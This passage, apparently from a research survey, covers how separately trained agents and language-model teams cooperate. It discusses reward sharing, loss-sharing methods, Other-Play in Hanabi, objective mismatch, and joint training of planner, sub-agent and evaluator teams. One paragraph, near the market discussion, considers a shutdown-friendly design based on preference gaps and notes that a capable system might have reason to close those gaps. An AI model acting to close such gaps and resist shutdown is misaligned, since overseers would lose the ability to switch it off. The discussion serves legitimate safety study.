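OpenAI wanted the heroes to maximise the team's success, which meant a team spirit of 1, but it started training at about 0.2 and raised the value gradually to make credit assignment easier. By the noise calculation in the previous section, full sharing among five heroes multiplies the number of attempts each one needs by five, while a team spirit of 0.2 adds only about 1%. The heroes could therefore learn the basics of the game from a clear signal and learn to work together later. OpenAI reported that early agents stole kills from their teammates, and that agents with higher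 team spirit joined fights together and saved one another. Other things also changed during training, so these observations don't isolate the effect of team spirit.

Agents can also learn how to share. In D3C, a method from Ian Gemp and colleagues at DeepMind, the agents adjust the sharing weights themselves. As *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes it, each agent controls one row of a matrix, and that row sets how the agent's own loss is divided among all the agents. Every row adds up to 1, so sharing redistributes losses without changing their total. The weights change to reduce the price of anarchy, which compares the total loss when every agent pursues its own objective with the lowest total possible. A further term keeps the agents close to their original objectives.

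One test case is a road network with four drivers and two routes. Each route has one stretch that always takes 45 minutes and another that takes 10 minutes per car on it. With two cars on each route, every trip takes 65 minutes. Then the city opens a shortcut that lets drivers use both of the stretches that depend on traffic. Even with all four cars on it, such a stretch takes only 40 minutes, so every driver prefers it to the 45-minute one. All four take the shortcut, and every trip now takes 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

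A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85 minutes but would save each of the others 10. If the driver's loss put weight $w$ on the others' average time and $1-w$ on the driver's own, switching would reduce that loss when $10w>5(1-w)$, or when $w$ is above one third. A driver could therefore give the others' time less weight than their own and still have reason to switch.

Loss-sharing is useful when the agents' interests partly overlap, but Kwon and colleagues also show two cases where it can't help. If all the agents already have the same loss, a weighted average of their losses is that same loss. If the losses are exactly opposed, as with $xy$ and $-xy$, no weights that add up to 1 move the agents towards the equilibrium.

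A developer who cares only about the agents' total reward can sometimes do better by having them share rewards partly rather than fully. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2023), David Radke, Kate Larson and Tim Brecht divided agents into teams and varied how much each agent's reward depended on its own result, its team's and the whole population's. In one of their games, Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, but only picking apples earns a reward. The average reward was significantly higher in two arrangements with partly shared rewards than when all agents shared everything.

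In a follow-up, *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023), Radke and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. Sharing rewards with teammates helps agents specialise, because an agent that cleans the river also benefits from the apples others pick. But credit assignment gets harder as the team grows. A small team can therefore learn a better division of labour than a large one, even though a full team reward still correctly describes the best outcome.

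### Cooperation with separate rewards

Agents can also learn to cooperate without any sharing of rewards. Piche and colleagues did this by changing the update, with a method called Advantage Alignment. An advantage, written $A$, measures how much better an action turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces agent 1's action at time $t$ in proportion to $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment uses

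$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If things have recently gone well for agent 1, training reinforces actions that help agent 2. If they have gone badly, it discourages those actions. This resembles a reward mixing weight that depends on how the game has gone so far, and it can become negative.

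The resulting agents cooperated with each other in Trust-and-Split, averaging 41.6, and lost only narrowly to the greedy agents, 26.2 to 30.0. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against a frozen copy of one of them, it learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it more reward. The method isn't fully reliable, as two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play.

In the Google paper *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) kept the separate rewards and a standard training method, and changed only the partners. Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma in games of 100 rounds, half against another learning agent and half against simple programs. These programs chose at random, with fixed probabilities that depended only on the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had, so they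 had to work it out from the partner's moves.

These agents learned to cooperate with each other. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, and so did agents that knew who their partner was from the start. It seems odd that more information should make cooperation fail. Weis and colleagues explain it with a series of further experiments:

1. They trained an agent against the simple programs only. It learned to recognise its partner's strategy during a game and to switch to the best reply.
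2. They froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned extortion: it played so that the first did best by cooperating, while the second kept the larger share of the gains.
3. They trained two such extortioners against each other. Each one's pressure made the other cooperate more, first within a game and then, through the updates to their weights, from the start.

An agent that already knows its partner doesn't need to adapt during the game, so its partner can't influence it and the process never begins.

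The agents were small networks playing a single two-player game, although VentureBeat described them as language models. Alexander Meulemans, who co-wrote the paper, told the magazine that developers could get the same effect with standard training methods for language models. Piche and colleagues' results suggest some caution. When they removed the extra term from their update but still trained each agent against older versions of itself, the agents became greedy in every run. Older copies of one agent may be too similar to provide the variety that the Google agents had.

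Even when the agents learn to cooperate, each is still trained to maximise its own payoff. They cooperate with partners that can lower that payoff if they defect, but the best reply to a simple program that always cooperates is to defect. Their cooperation therefore doesn't show that they have come to share a goal.

In other systems, the designer chooses separate rewards so that they serve a single purpose. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Michael Chang, Sidhant Kaushik and colleagues (2020) build one decision-maker out of modules that each maximize their own reward by buying and selling the right to act. At every step, the modules bid in an auction. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid and carries out its action. It keeps any reward that follows and receives the payment from the winner of the next auction.

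Suppose module C can finish a task at once for a reward of 4. Module A earns nothing directly, but gets the task to a point where module B can finish it for 10. If B is the only bidder at that point, it pays A nothing. A then gains nothing by acting, so C wins the first auction and the system earns 4. Chang and colleagues solve this by including two copies of each module. The two copies of B bid against each other up to 10, and the winner pays that 10 to whichever module acted before it. The copies of A will therefore also bid up to 10, ignoring any discount, and outbid C, so the system earns 10 even though no module was trained on the total.

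Under the paper's assumptions, the best policy for the whole task is a Nash equilibrium in which each module bids what its action is worth. As with the common-payoff games earlier, learning isn't guaranteed to reach that equilibrium. The payment is essential. Ben-Gal and Tong's winner-take-all rule also rewarded only the selected agent, but being selected cost nothing, so an agent could gain by being persuasive. In an auction, an agent that expects to be right 60% of the time would have to outbid one that expects to be right 90% of the time, paying 0.9 for something worth 0.6 to it.

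### Is a market an agent?

Some theorists identify agents by testing whether they can be exploited. They describe an agent as something that maximises a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes the agent prefers. The usual argument is that a system without a utility function can be exploited. For example, a system that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, with less money. It is similarly hard to make easy money from a stock market, even though nobody designs one to solve a single decision problem.

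John Wentworth argues that this overlooks an important case. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he imagines a committee that orders a pizza and changes the order only if everyone agrees. One member prefers pepperoni and the other prefers mushrooms, so whichever pizza they have, one of them vetoes a switch. An outsider can't lead the committee in circles, because no member accepts a change for the worse. But no utility function over pizzas describes its choices. The function would have to give pepperoni a higher number than mushrooms when the committee has pepperoni, and a lower number when it has mushrooms. Equal numbers would mean that the committee didn't mind switching, but it refuses to switch.

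A market works in much the same way, since nobody has to accept a trade that makes them worse off. Suppose a market consists of Alice, who mainly likes peppers, and Bob, who mainly likes mushrooms. Their utilities are

$$U_{\text{Alice}}=2\ln p+\ln m\qquad\qquad U_{\text{Bob}}=\ln p+2\ln m$$

for $p$ peppers and $m$ mushrooms. The market as a whole holds 200 peppers and 100 mushrooms, and an outsider offers it 100 mushrooms for 100 peppers. If Alice owns practically everything, the trade would lower her utility by $\ln 2$, and the market refuses. If Bob owns practically everything, it would raise his by the same amount, and the market accepts. The total holdings and the offer are the same in both cases. What the market prefers depends on who is rich, which the totals don't show.

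Wentworth also argues that any system with consistent preferences over a finite set of outcomes can be described as such a committee, in which each member maximises its own utility. He suggests that a committee might be a better model of people than a single utility function.

Four years later he changed his mind about part of this. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with David Lorell, credits the researcher Nate Soares with the objection that such a committee misses opportunities. In their example, David's favorite pizza topping is anchovy, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John's is pepperoni, then mushroom, then anchovy. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but if they have a mushroom pizza and the only offer is anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and the offer is pepperoni, David vetoes it. They could do better by signing a contract in advance in which each gives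 up one of these vetoes. They could then trade mushroom for anchovy and later anchovy for pepperoni. To keep the contract fair, they can apply each concession only with a certain probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members who can make such contracts have an incentive to keep making them until the group acts like a single utility maximiser. They present this as an outline, not a full proof. The members must agree on which offers are likely, and their bargaining must not break down. They must also be able to commit to their contracts, because David would like to veto the switch from anchovy to pepperoni when it is offered.

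Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, reconstructs his original disagreement with Wentworth. In the dialogue, Alice and Bob receive two offers. The first would cost Alice one pepper and give Bob two mushrooms, and the second would give Alice three peppers and cost Bob two mushrooms. Wentworth argues that Alice would veto the first and Bob the second, and concludes that "Aggregates of agents aren't agents!" Soares replies that sensible traders would accept both offers, since Alice would end up two peppers ahead and could give one to Bob. Wentworth accepts much of this, but points out that some systems, such as the organs of a body, don't make side deals, and that many real systems do no more than avoid being exploited.

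People may disagree about whether a system is an agent because they apply different standards. If an agent is anything that an outsider can't exploit, a market is an agent. If an agent must also take every opportunity that would benefit all its parts, a market is an agent only when its traders can make deals and keep them. For AI systems whose parts have separate rewards, this makes communication, side payments and binding commitments at least as important as the rewards. Parts that began with conflicting objectives could act as one agent after training, even if no one trained them to share a goal.

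The disagreement also matters for proposals to make AI systems easier to switch off. Elliott Thornley has suggested giving a system gaps in its preferences like those of the pizza committee, so that it wouldn't try to influence whether someone shuts it down. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a capable system might have a reason to close those gaps.

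## What happens when agents trained apart for the same goal are put together?

Two agents with the same goal can each work well with their own training partner and still fail as a pair. The two taxis from different companies failed when both drove to the same group of passengers. Agents can often reach a goal in several equally good ways, but a team needs all its members to use the same one. Researchers, following the philosopher David Lewis, call such a shared habit a convention. The rival firms' delivery robots followed one when they both kept to the right, although the left would have worked just as well.

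### Ten equally good levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a small game. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. The team earns 1 if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. If the players pull lever $k$ with probabilities $p_k$ and $q_k$, the expected payoff is

$$V=\sum_{k=1}^{10}p_k\,q_k$$

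If a softmax sets each player's probabilities, the gradient for the first player's score for lever $k$, $\eta_k$, has the same form as in the earlier calculation with a mixture of policies:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\eta_k}=p_k\,(q_k-V)$$

If the first player starts by pulling every lever equally often, $V$ is 0.1. The second player's random starting weights might make it pull lever 4 more often than the others, say with probability 0.12. The gradient for lever 4 is then 0.1 × (0.12 − 0.1) = 0.002, while the gradients for the other levers are slightly negative. The first player therefore shifts towards lever 4, which makes the second player favour it more, until both always pull lever 4 and earn 1.

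In another training run, the starting weights might favour lever 7, and that pair will also earn 1. But if the two pairs swap partners, both new pairs earn nothing. Each lever is equally likely to become the convention, so agents from two different runs match with probability 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Partners trained together earn 1, while partners trained apart earn 0.1 on average, the same as if they pulled levers at random. Researchers call a test with training partners self-play and a test with partners from other runs cross-play.

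Now suppose that one of the ten levers gives a reward of only 0.9. A pair trained together does best by choosing one of the other nine, so agents from different runs match one time in nine and get an average reward of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the best choice for agents that have not trained together, because if they all pull it, any two of them will get 0.9.

### Strong teams with incompatible members

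The card game Hanabi has the same problem on a larger scale. Players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, each built in order from 1 to 5. Each card played correctly earns a point, so the maximum is 25, and three mistakes end the game. Players can see their partners' cards but not their own. To give a hint, a player uses one of a limited supply of tokens and points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number.

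Hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal content. Suppose the red 1 and 2 are on the table and a player has just drawn the red 3. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained one agent that would usually hint "3" here and another that prefers to hint colours and would be more likely to hint "red". Either hint works if the partner knows it means "play this card".

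Hu and colleagues trained agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. For each version of the method, they trained twelve agents, using four network designs and three random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and other random choices in a run. The average scores were:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
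|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The plain SAD agents played almost perfectly with their training partners, but scored only about a tenth as much when paired with agents trained separately. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

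All these agents trained on the same score in the same game, so they share a goal, but they learned different habits. Joint training teaches agents the habits they need to work as a team, but those habits are specific to the partners they trained with. A poor cross-play score is therefore not evidence that two agents have different goals.

### Training without arbitrary conventions

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, keeps the team reward but changes the partner with which an agent practises. It uses the symmetries of a game, meaning ways of relabelling it that leave the payoffs unchanged, such as renumbering the equal levers or exchanging red and blue in Hanabi. Write $\phi$ for a symmetry drawn at random from the set $\Phi$ of all of them, and $\phi(\pi_2)$ for the second agent's policy after the relabelling. Ordinary training maximises $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$, and Other-Play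 maximises

$$J_{\text{OP}}=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

In the game with one 0.9 lever, suppose both agents have learned to pull lever 4, one of the nine equal levers. After relabelling, the second agent is equally likely to pull any of those nine, so the pair gets an average reward of only 1/9. Relabelling never changes the 0.9 lever, because no other lever has the same reward, so a pair that has learned to pull it still gets 0.9. In 30 runs, agents trained with Other-Play chose this lever and coordinated as well with partners from other runs as with their own.

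In Hanabi, the training program randomly relabels the five colours in every game, separately for each agent, using one of 120 possible relabellings. If an agent gives a blue hint to mean "discard your first card", its partner may receive it as green in one game and yellow in the next, so the habit doesn't help and training doesn't reinforce it.

Adding Other-Play to plain SAD raised its cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 with almost no loss in self-play. The extra prediction task alone raised cross-play even more. It trains agents to predict whether each of their cards is playable, discardable or unknown, which encourages them to act on what they can infer about the cards. The two changes together brought the cross-play score within two points of the self-play score.

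Hu and colleagues also prove that Other-Play is the best learning method for designers who cannot agree on labels. If one designer uses it, the other can do no better than to use it too. Without common labels, each designer is effectively choosing at random among all the relabelled versions of a policy, and Other-Play finds the policy that does best under those conditions.

Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on the labels it shuffles. One agent in the Hanabi experiments used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention works under all 120 relabellings of the colours, but a partner from another run would not necessarily have learned it. The method also needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance.

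Cui and colleagues avoid that requirement by training a series of agents. The first learns to play with a partner that acts at random. The partner's moves carry no hidden messages, so the agent learns to use only the literal content of hints. Each later agent trains with the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried this approach without success, but Cui and colleagues made it work by training all the agents at the same time. When they trained the agents one after another, each agent overfitted to its fixed partner and learned arbitrary conventions again. An orchestrator that trains with frozen sub-agents could overfit to them in the same way.

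People who can't agree in advance often choose something that stands out. If one of the ten levers were red, two strangers would probably both pull it. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) apply this idea by training agents to align their visual attention on prominent objects. They report that these agents coordinate better with unknown partners than agents trained with methods based on symmetry alone.

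### Is cross-play a sufficient test?

Cross-play between random seeds is easy to run, but agents that meet in practice may differ in more than their seeds. In zero-shot coordination, designers agree on a learning method and train their agents independently, and the agents then have to coordinate without having practised together. In ad hoc teamwork, the partner may be an agent trained by any method, or a person.

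Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, examine the first of these settings. Two companies that implement the same published method will write different code, and these differences might matter more than a change of seed. The researchers created 22 versions of an Other-Play program for Yokai, another cooperative game, varying details such as the network type, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule. They trained eight agents with each version and kept the 11 versions whose agents did well enough in self-play. In cross-play, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

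For Other-Play, then, changing the seed seems to be a reasonable substitute for changing the code. But the study covers only one game, one learning algorithm and one coordination method. One team also wrote all the versions, and independent teams might interpret the published method differently. Network design seemed to matter in the Hanabi experiments. Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other when trained with Other-Play, but cross-play got worse as the networks grew more complex.

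Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* that cross-play within one method isn't a rigorous test, because agents with the same training may implicitly know how their partners behave. This is compatible with the Yokai result, since Wolski and colleagues assume that everyone has agreed on the method. Cross-play between seeds can be a good test of zero-shot coordination even if it is a poor test of ad hoc teamwork.

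Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game of Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong agent trained by ordinary self-play. With people, the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and the self-play agent averaged 9.15. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Teams made three mistakes, which ended the game early, in 85% of games with the self-play agent and 45% of games with the Other-Play agent.

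### Playing with people

Unfamiliar partners are difficult for people too. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents trained with human data outscored human experts at Hanabi when playing with a wide range of strangers, though each expert had played for more than 500 hours. The experts appeared to do clearly better than the agents when the partner was another expert, although there were few such games. They had probably learned conventions that helped mainly with people who knew the same ones.

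In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built artificial partners that imitate people, to make testing cheaper and repeatable. The partners first learned to copy moves from more than 147,000 games on the website hanab.live, whose players learn from a published collection of conventions. They then practised with copies of themselves and were penalised for departing from the human style. The researchers tested several methods with these partners, including agents designed for zero-shot coordination and one based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. They concluded that current methods still have great difficulty coordinating with such partners.

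A low score with a new partner doesn't reveal which conventions the two failed to share. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measure conventions directly. For every card that a player puts down, they calculate the probability that the play will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then compare the average prediction with what happened:

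$$\text{convention gap}=\text{predicted failure rate}-\text{actual failure rate}$$

If 40% of a set of plays should fail based on the literal hints but only 14% do, the gap of 26 percentage points means the players were also getting information from somewhere else. This doesn't prove that a convention exists, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards will also produce a gap.

Fukushima and Puphal compared people from hanab.live with a series of agents, each using conventions more than the last. The first agent, which had learned to read hints literally, had a gap of 1.57 points. The gap was 21.68 points for the fifth agent and 26.16 for the people. Skill doesn't explain the difference, since the fifth agent averaged 24.16 points a game and the people averaged 18.52.

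Much of the remaining difference comes from hints that mention one card but point to another. For example, a hint about a red 2 could tell a player that another of their cards is the red 1. When people played a card immediately after a colour hint about a different card, the gap was 61.3 points, compared with 13.7 for the fifth agent. The study compares separate games rather than pairing people with agents, but an agent that never learned to use such hints would probably miss them from a human partner.

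The researchers also blocked some of the agents' conventions. Blocking one situation in which an agent relied heavily on conventions lowered the score little more than blocking equally frequent plays at random, because the agent conveyed the same meaning in other situations. Blocking several such situations together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the drops from blocking each one separately added up to only 0.77. An agent's conventions can replace one another, so correcting a single habit may not be enough to adapt the agent to a new partner.

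### Parts with different jobs

Parts with different jobs also need to work together. Developers often train each part on a separate objective, even though they have one goal for the whole system.

Model-based reinforcement learning is a well-studied case. One part, the model, predicts what will happen after each possible action. Another, the controller, uses the predictions to choose actions. If $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $r$ the reward, the two parts maximise

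$$\text{model: }\sum_i\log p_\theta(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\qquad\qquad\text{controller: }\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The model's objective contains no reward and counts every recorded transition equally, although some matter far more to the controller than others. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem objective mismatch in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

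Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a staircase, and 1% of its data comes from the edge of the stairs. One model is always wrong at the edge and always right elsewhere, so its accuracy is 99%. A second model is always right at the edge and right 95% of the time elsewhere, so its accuracy is about 95%. The first model is better by the usual measure, but a robot that plans with it may fall down the stairs.

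Lambert and colleagues looked for this effect in two simulated control tasks, comparing 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a moving cart and 2,400 for making a two-legged figure run. Models that predicted better on data from expert play also tended to earn more reward, but the researchers found no clear relationship on data from the full range of situations.

They also took one good model for the pole task and searched for small changes that would lower the controller's reward without making the predictions less accurate. By adjusting only the last layer, about 1% of the weights, they reduced the reward from 176 to 98 while slightly improving the predictions. Two models can therefore do equally well on the training objective even though one is much less useful to the controller. Because the search was deliberate, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

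A controller can make the problem worse. *Mismatched No More* (2021) points out that it may seek out the few situations in which an otherwise accurate model is wrong, because the model's errors can make bad actions look good. The paper proposes training the model and policy together on a single objective, a lower bound on the policy's reward. An algorithm loosely based on this bound performed about as well as earlier methods, and better on some tasks where exploration is difficult. Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to data near the best path, which helped when data was scarce but requires knowing that path in advance.

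### Retraining a search system on its answers

Question-answering systems that search a collection of documents also divide the work among modules, which might rewrite the question, select documents or write the answer. Developers usually train each module on its own examples. In *SmartRAG*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue for training the modules together so that each adapts to how the others work.

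Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with a rewriter, a selector and an answer writer. They first trained each module to imitate good examples of its task. Then they used reinforcement learning to train all three on a common reward, the final answer's F1 score, which measures how closely its words match the correct answer. Each module also had its own small penalty for faults such as excessive length.

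The second stage raised the F1 score from 44.7 to 48.3 on HotpotQA and from 43.0 to 46.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. On AmbigQA, where one document is usually enough, the score rose from 46.7 to 48.6.

The common reward may not account for the whole gain, because the second stage also added training and replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. A fairer comparison is a system that used reinforcement learning to train only a rewriter. It scored 46.3 on HotpotQA, but it had no selector. Leaving any one module out of the joint stage also gave worse results than including all three. But the three modules shared the same weights, so the study doesn't show how well separately owned networks would adapt to each other.

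Song, Long and Chang (2026), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, used two separate networks, a reranker that orders the documents and a generator that writes the answer. Both learned from the same reward, which was 1 if the answer contained the correct one and 0 otherwise. The researchers then exchanged the trained networks for the originals. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the percentages of correct answers were:

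| | Original generator | Jointly trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| **Original reranker** | 63.21 | 69.77 |
| **Jointly trained reranker** | 62.46 | 72.49 |

The jointly trained generator kept most of its gains when paired with the original reranker, scoring 6.6 points higher than the generator it had replaced. A generator trained alone reached only 63.37. Song and colleagues suggest that joint training taught the generator to depend less on the exact order of the documents, and shuffling them lowered its accuracy by only 0.36 points. Joint training can therefore also make a component less dependent on how its partner behaves.

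The reranker's gains depended much more on the generator it was paired with. It added 2.7 points with the generator it had trained with, but with the original generator it did 0.75 points worse than the reranker it had replaced. That loss is small and may be due to chance, but on the three other question sets where the researchers tried these swaps, the reranker gained less than half a point with the original generator. A developer who installs a different generator can't assume that the reranker will still be an improvement.

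## Do language models trained together make better teams than those trained apart?

Most language models learn to answer questions alone, which is a handicap when they have to work in a team. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured this handicap using decision problems from law, finance, medicine and software engineering. They identified a minimal set of facts that settled each problem, then gave those facts either to a single model or to a team in which each member held one fact and a coordinator questioned the members one at a time. Across eight models, the teams' success rate was on average 22.9 percentage points lower than the single models'. It fell by a further 19.9 points when the members had to find their facts in source documents.

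Joint training could reduce such losses by letting models adapt to each other. But a jointly trained team can also score higher because its members had more practice, because it calls a model several times per question, or because one member has a useful tool. A test of whether training together helped must hold these other advantages fixed.

### Training together or alone

An early method, MAPoRL (2025), trains language models that debate a question with each other, and bases part of their reward on the discussion. According to *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, it improved on training a single agent. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares MAPoRL with a different kind of team on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The small model Phi-3-mini scored 65.0% alone and 81.0% after MAPoRL training. A team in which one agent reasoned and the other used tools scored 84.4% without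 any training and 88.7% with it. Giving the agents different roles and a tool therefore did at least as much as training the debaters together.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, made a more systematic comparison. They trained three kinds of team, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems:

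- In the first, a generator writes an answer and an evaluator either accepts it or sends it back with comments. On mathematics, the generator gets up to three turns.
- In the second, three voters answer separately and an aggregator decides on the final answer.
- In the third, an orchestrator proposes a plan, three workers write solutions and a synthesiser writes the final answer.

The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It resembles REINFORCE, with the mean reward $\bar R$ of several attempts at the same problem as the baseline, but it also divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_R$. The update for an attempt with reward $R_k$ is proportional to

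$$A_k=\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the successful attempts get 1.73 and the others −0.58. Every role in an attempt gets the same value, so a voter with a wrong answer still gets 1.73 if the team's answer was right.

With 1.7 billion parameters and a separate policy for each kind of role, the teams solved these percentages of the mathematics problems:

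| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one response | 25.9 | 49.9 |
| Generator and evaluator | 28.7 | 57.6 |
| Voters and aggregator | 31.2 | 50.9 |
| Orchestrator, workers and synthesiser | 32.1 | 55.5 |

All three jointly trained teams scored higher than the single model, but they also called a model several times per problem. Zeng and colleagues therefore filled every role in each team with a copy of the model trained alone. These teams matched or beat the jointly trained voting and orchestrator teams on both mathematics and programming. Only the jointly trained generator and evaluator with separate policies did better than the matching team of copies, on mathematics at all three model sizes and on programming at the two smaller ones.

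Joint training didn't make the individual members better at solving problems, either. On mathematics, the voters, the workers and the generator's first attempts were all less accurate than the model trained alone. Rewarding wrong answers in successful attempts contributed to this, but it wasn't the only cause, because voters trained on their own answers were also less accurate.

### Why it helps when agents answer each other

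In this study, the generator and evaluator were the only pair that could respond to each other's work over several turns. Each response was limited to 5,120 tokens, and many first attempts were cut off before they were finished. The evaluator learned to send most of these back. The generator learned to finish a first attempt mainly when it was likely to be right, and to complete the others on a later turn.

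A generator's best policy can depend on what the evaluator has learned. Suppose a generator is running out of space. If it writes down its best guess, it has a 30% chance of being right. If it leaves the answer unfinished and gets another turn, it has a 60% chance. When the evaluator returns unfinished answers with probability $s$, stopping gives the generator a $0.6s$ chance of being right, which is better than guessing if $s$ is above 0.5. A model trained alone never gets another turn, so guessing is always better for it, and it would not learn to leave answers unfinished.

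A voter has no such decision to make, because no other model replies to its answer. The aggregator learned little more than to pick the most common answer, so a voter could help mainly by being accurate, which it could have learned in separate training.

Two further tests suggest that the pair had partly learned to work around the length limit. At the two larger model sizes, a fixed rule that sent back every unfinished attempt did about as well as the trained evaluator. Letting the model trained alone write a longer response, of 10,240 or 15,360 tokens, closed most of the gap at those sizes. But with 1.7 billion parameters and the same fixed rule, the jointly trained generator clearly beat the one trained alone, although it used more turns. This is the study's best evidence that a model adapted to having a partner. Zeng and colleagues ran each training set-up only once, so some of the smaller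 differences could be due to chance.

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about which tasks suit a team. They calculate how many examples a learner needs before its policy is, with high probability, close to the best available. They divide an answer to a prompt $x$ into $K$ segments, written by different agents one after another, and consider two forms of the reward:

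$$R_{\text{indep}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i\big(x,y^{(i)}\big)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{dep}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i\big(x,y^{(i)},y^{(<i)}\big)$$

Here $y^{(i)}$ is agent $i$'s segment and $y^{(<i)}$ is everything written before it. In the first form, the segments are independent, and the number of examples needed depends mainly on the hardest segment. In the second form, the segments' difficulties add up, and a team has less advantage over a single agent.

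The two results are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Su and Wu compare several specialised learners with one that learns the whole task. If the segments are independent, no agent's writing affects the reward for another's segment, so dividing the task speeds up learning, but the agents could do just as well if trained separately. When the segments depend on each other, dividing the task helps less, but the agents can gain from adapting to each other.

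The gain from joint training was large in Plan-Path, a task from Zhao and colleagues in which two agents have to find a route across a 10 × 10 grid. One agent uses tools, and the other checks the results and chooses the moves. Both started from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and before further training the pair succeeded 10% of the time. Trained separately, the agents succeeded 11% and 14.5% of the time when tested alone, and 16% as a pair. Trained together, they succeeded 96% of the time. The tool user had learned to write search algorithms, and its partner to interpret and correct the results.

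This comparison is more direct than the one with copies of a single trained model, because both pairs had the same roles and differed in whether they had trained together. But it covers only one task and one small model. The result depends little on the researchers' new training method, since a pair trained jointly with ordinary GRPO already reached 82%.

### Training every agent or only some

Many developers train only some of the models in a team. Kimi's developers, for example, froze the sub-agents to avoid instability and the problem of assigning credit. Researchers at Ant Group tested joint training in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*. Their system had a main agent that planned and a sub-agent that searched the web, both based on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. After a first stage of training on simple questions, they trained either both agents or only the main one on harder questions.

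The system in which both agents were trained consistently did better on three sets of web research questions. It also earned higher training rewards than the system with a frozen sub-agent, which in turn earned higher rewards than a single agent with the same search tools. But training the sub-agent also gave it more practice at searching. The researchers did not compare it with a sub-agent that had practiced as much apart from the main agent, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from adaptation.

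The Ant Group team dealt with the credit problem by giving the sub-agent a reward of its own:

$$R_{\text{sub}}=0.1\,r_{\text{format}}+0.4\,r_{\text{answer}}+0.5\,r_{\text{search}}$$

The first term rewards a valid output format, the second rewards a correct final answer from the main agent, and the third is another language model's rating of the search. A sub-agent that searches well gets some reward even when the main agent answers incorrectly, but the two agents have different training objectives. Suppose a new style of searching raises the rating by 0.3 but lowers the probability of a correct final answer by 0.3. The sub-agent gains 0.15 from the rating and loses 0.12 from the answer, so training would reinforce the new style even though it harms the team.

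Developers can also freeze the agents in turn. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Capability Gap*, did this with a planner, which divides a task into subgoals, and an executor, which turns the subgoals into calls to tools. The planner first proposes 15 plans for each task. The researchers then measure how well each plan $s$ prepares the executor to produce the correct tool calls $a_1,\ldots,a_n$ for the task $x$:

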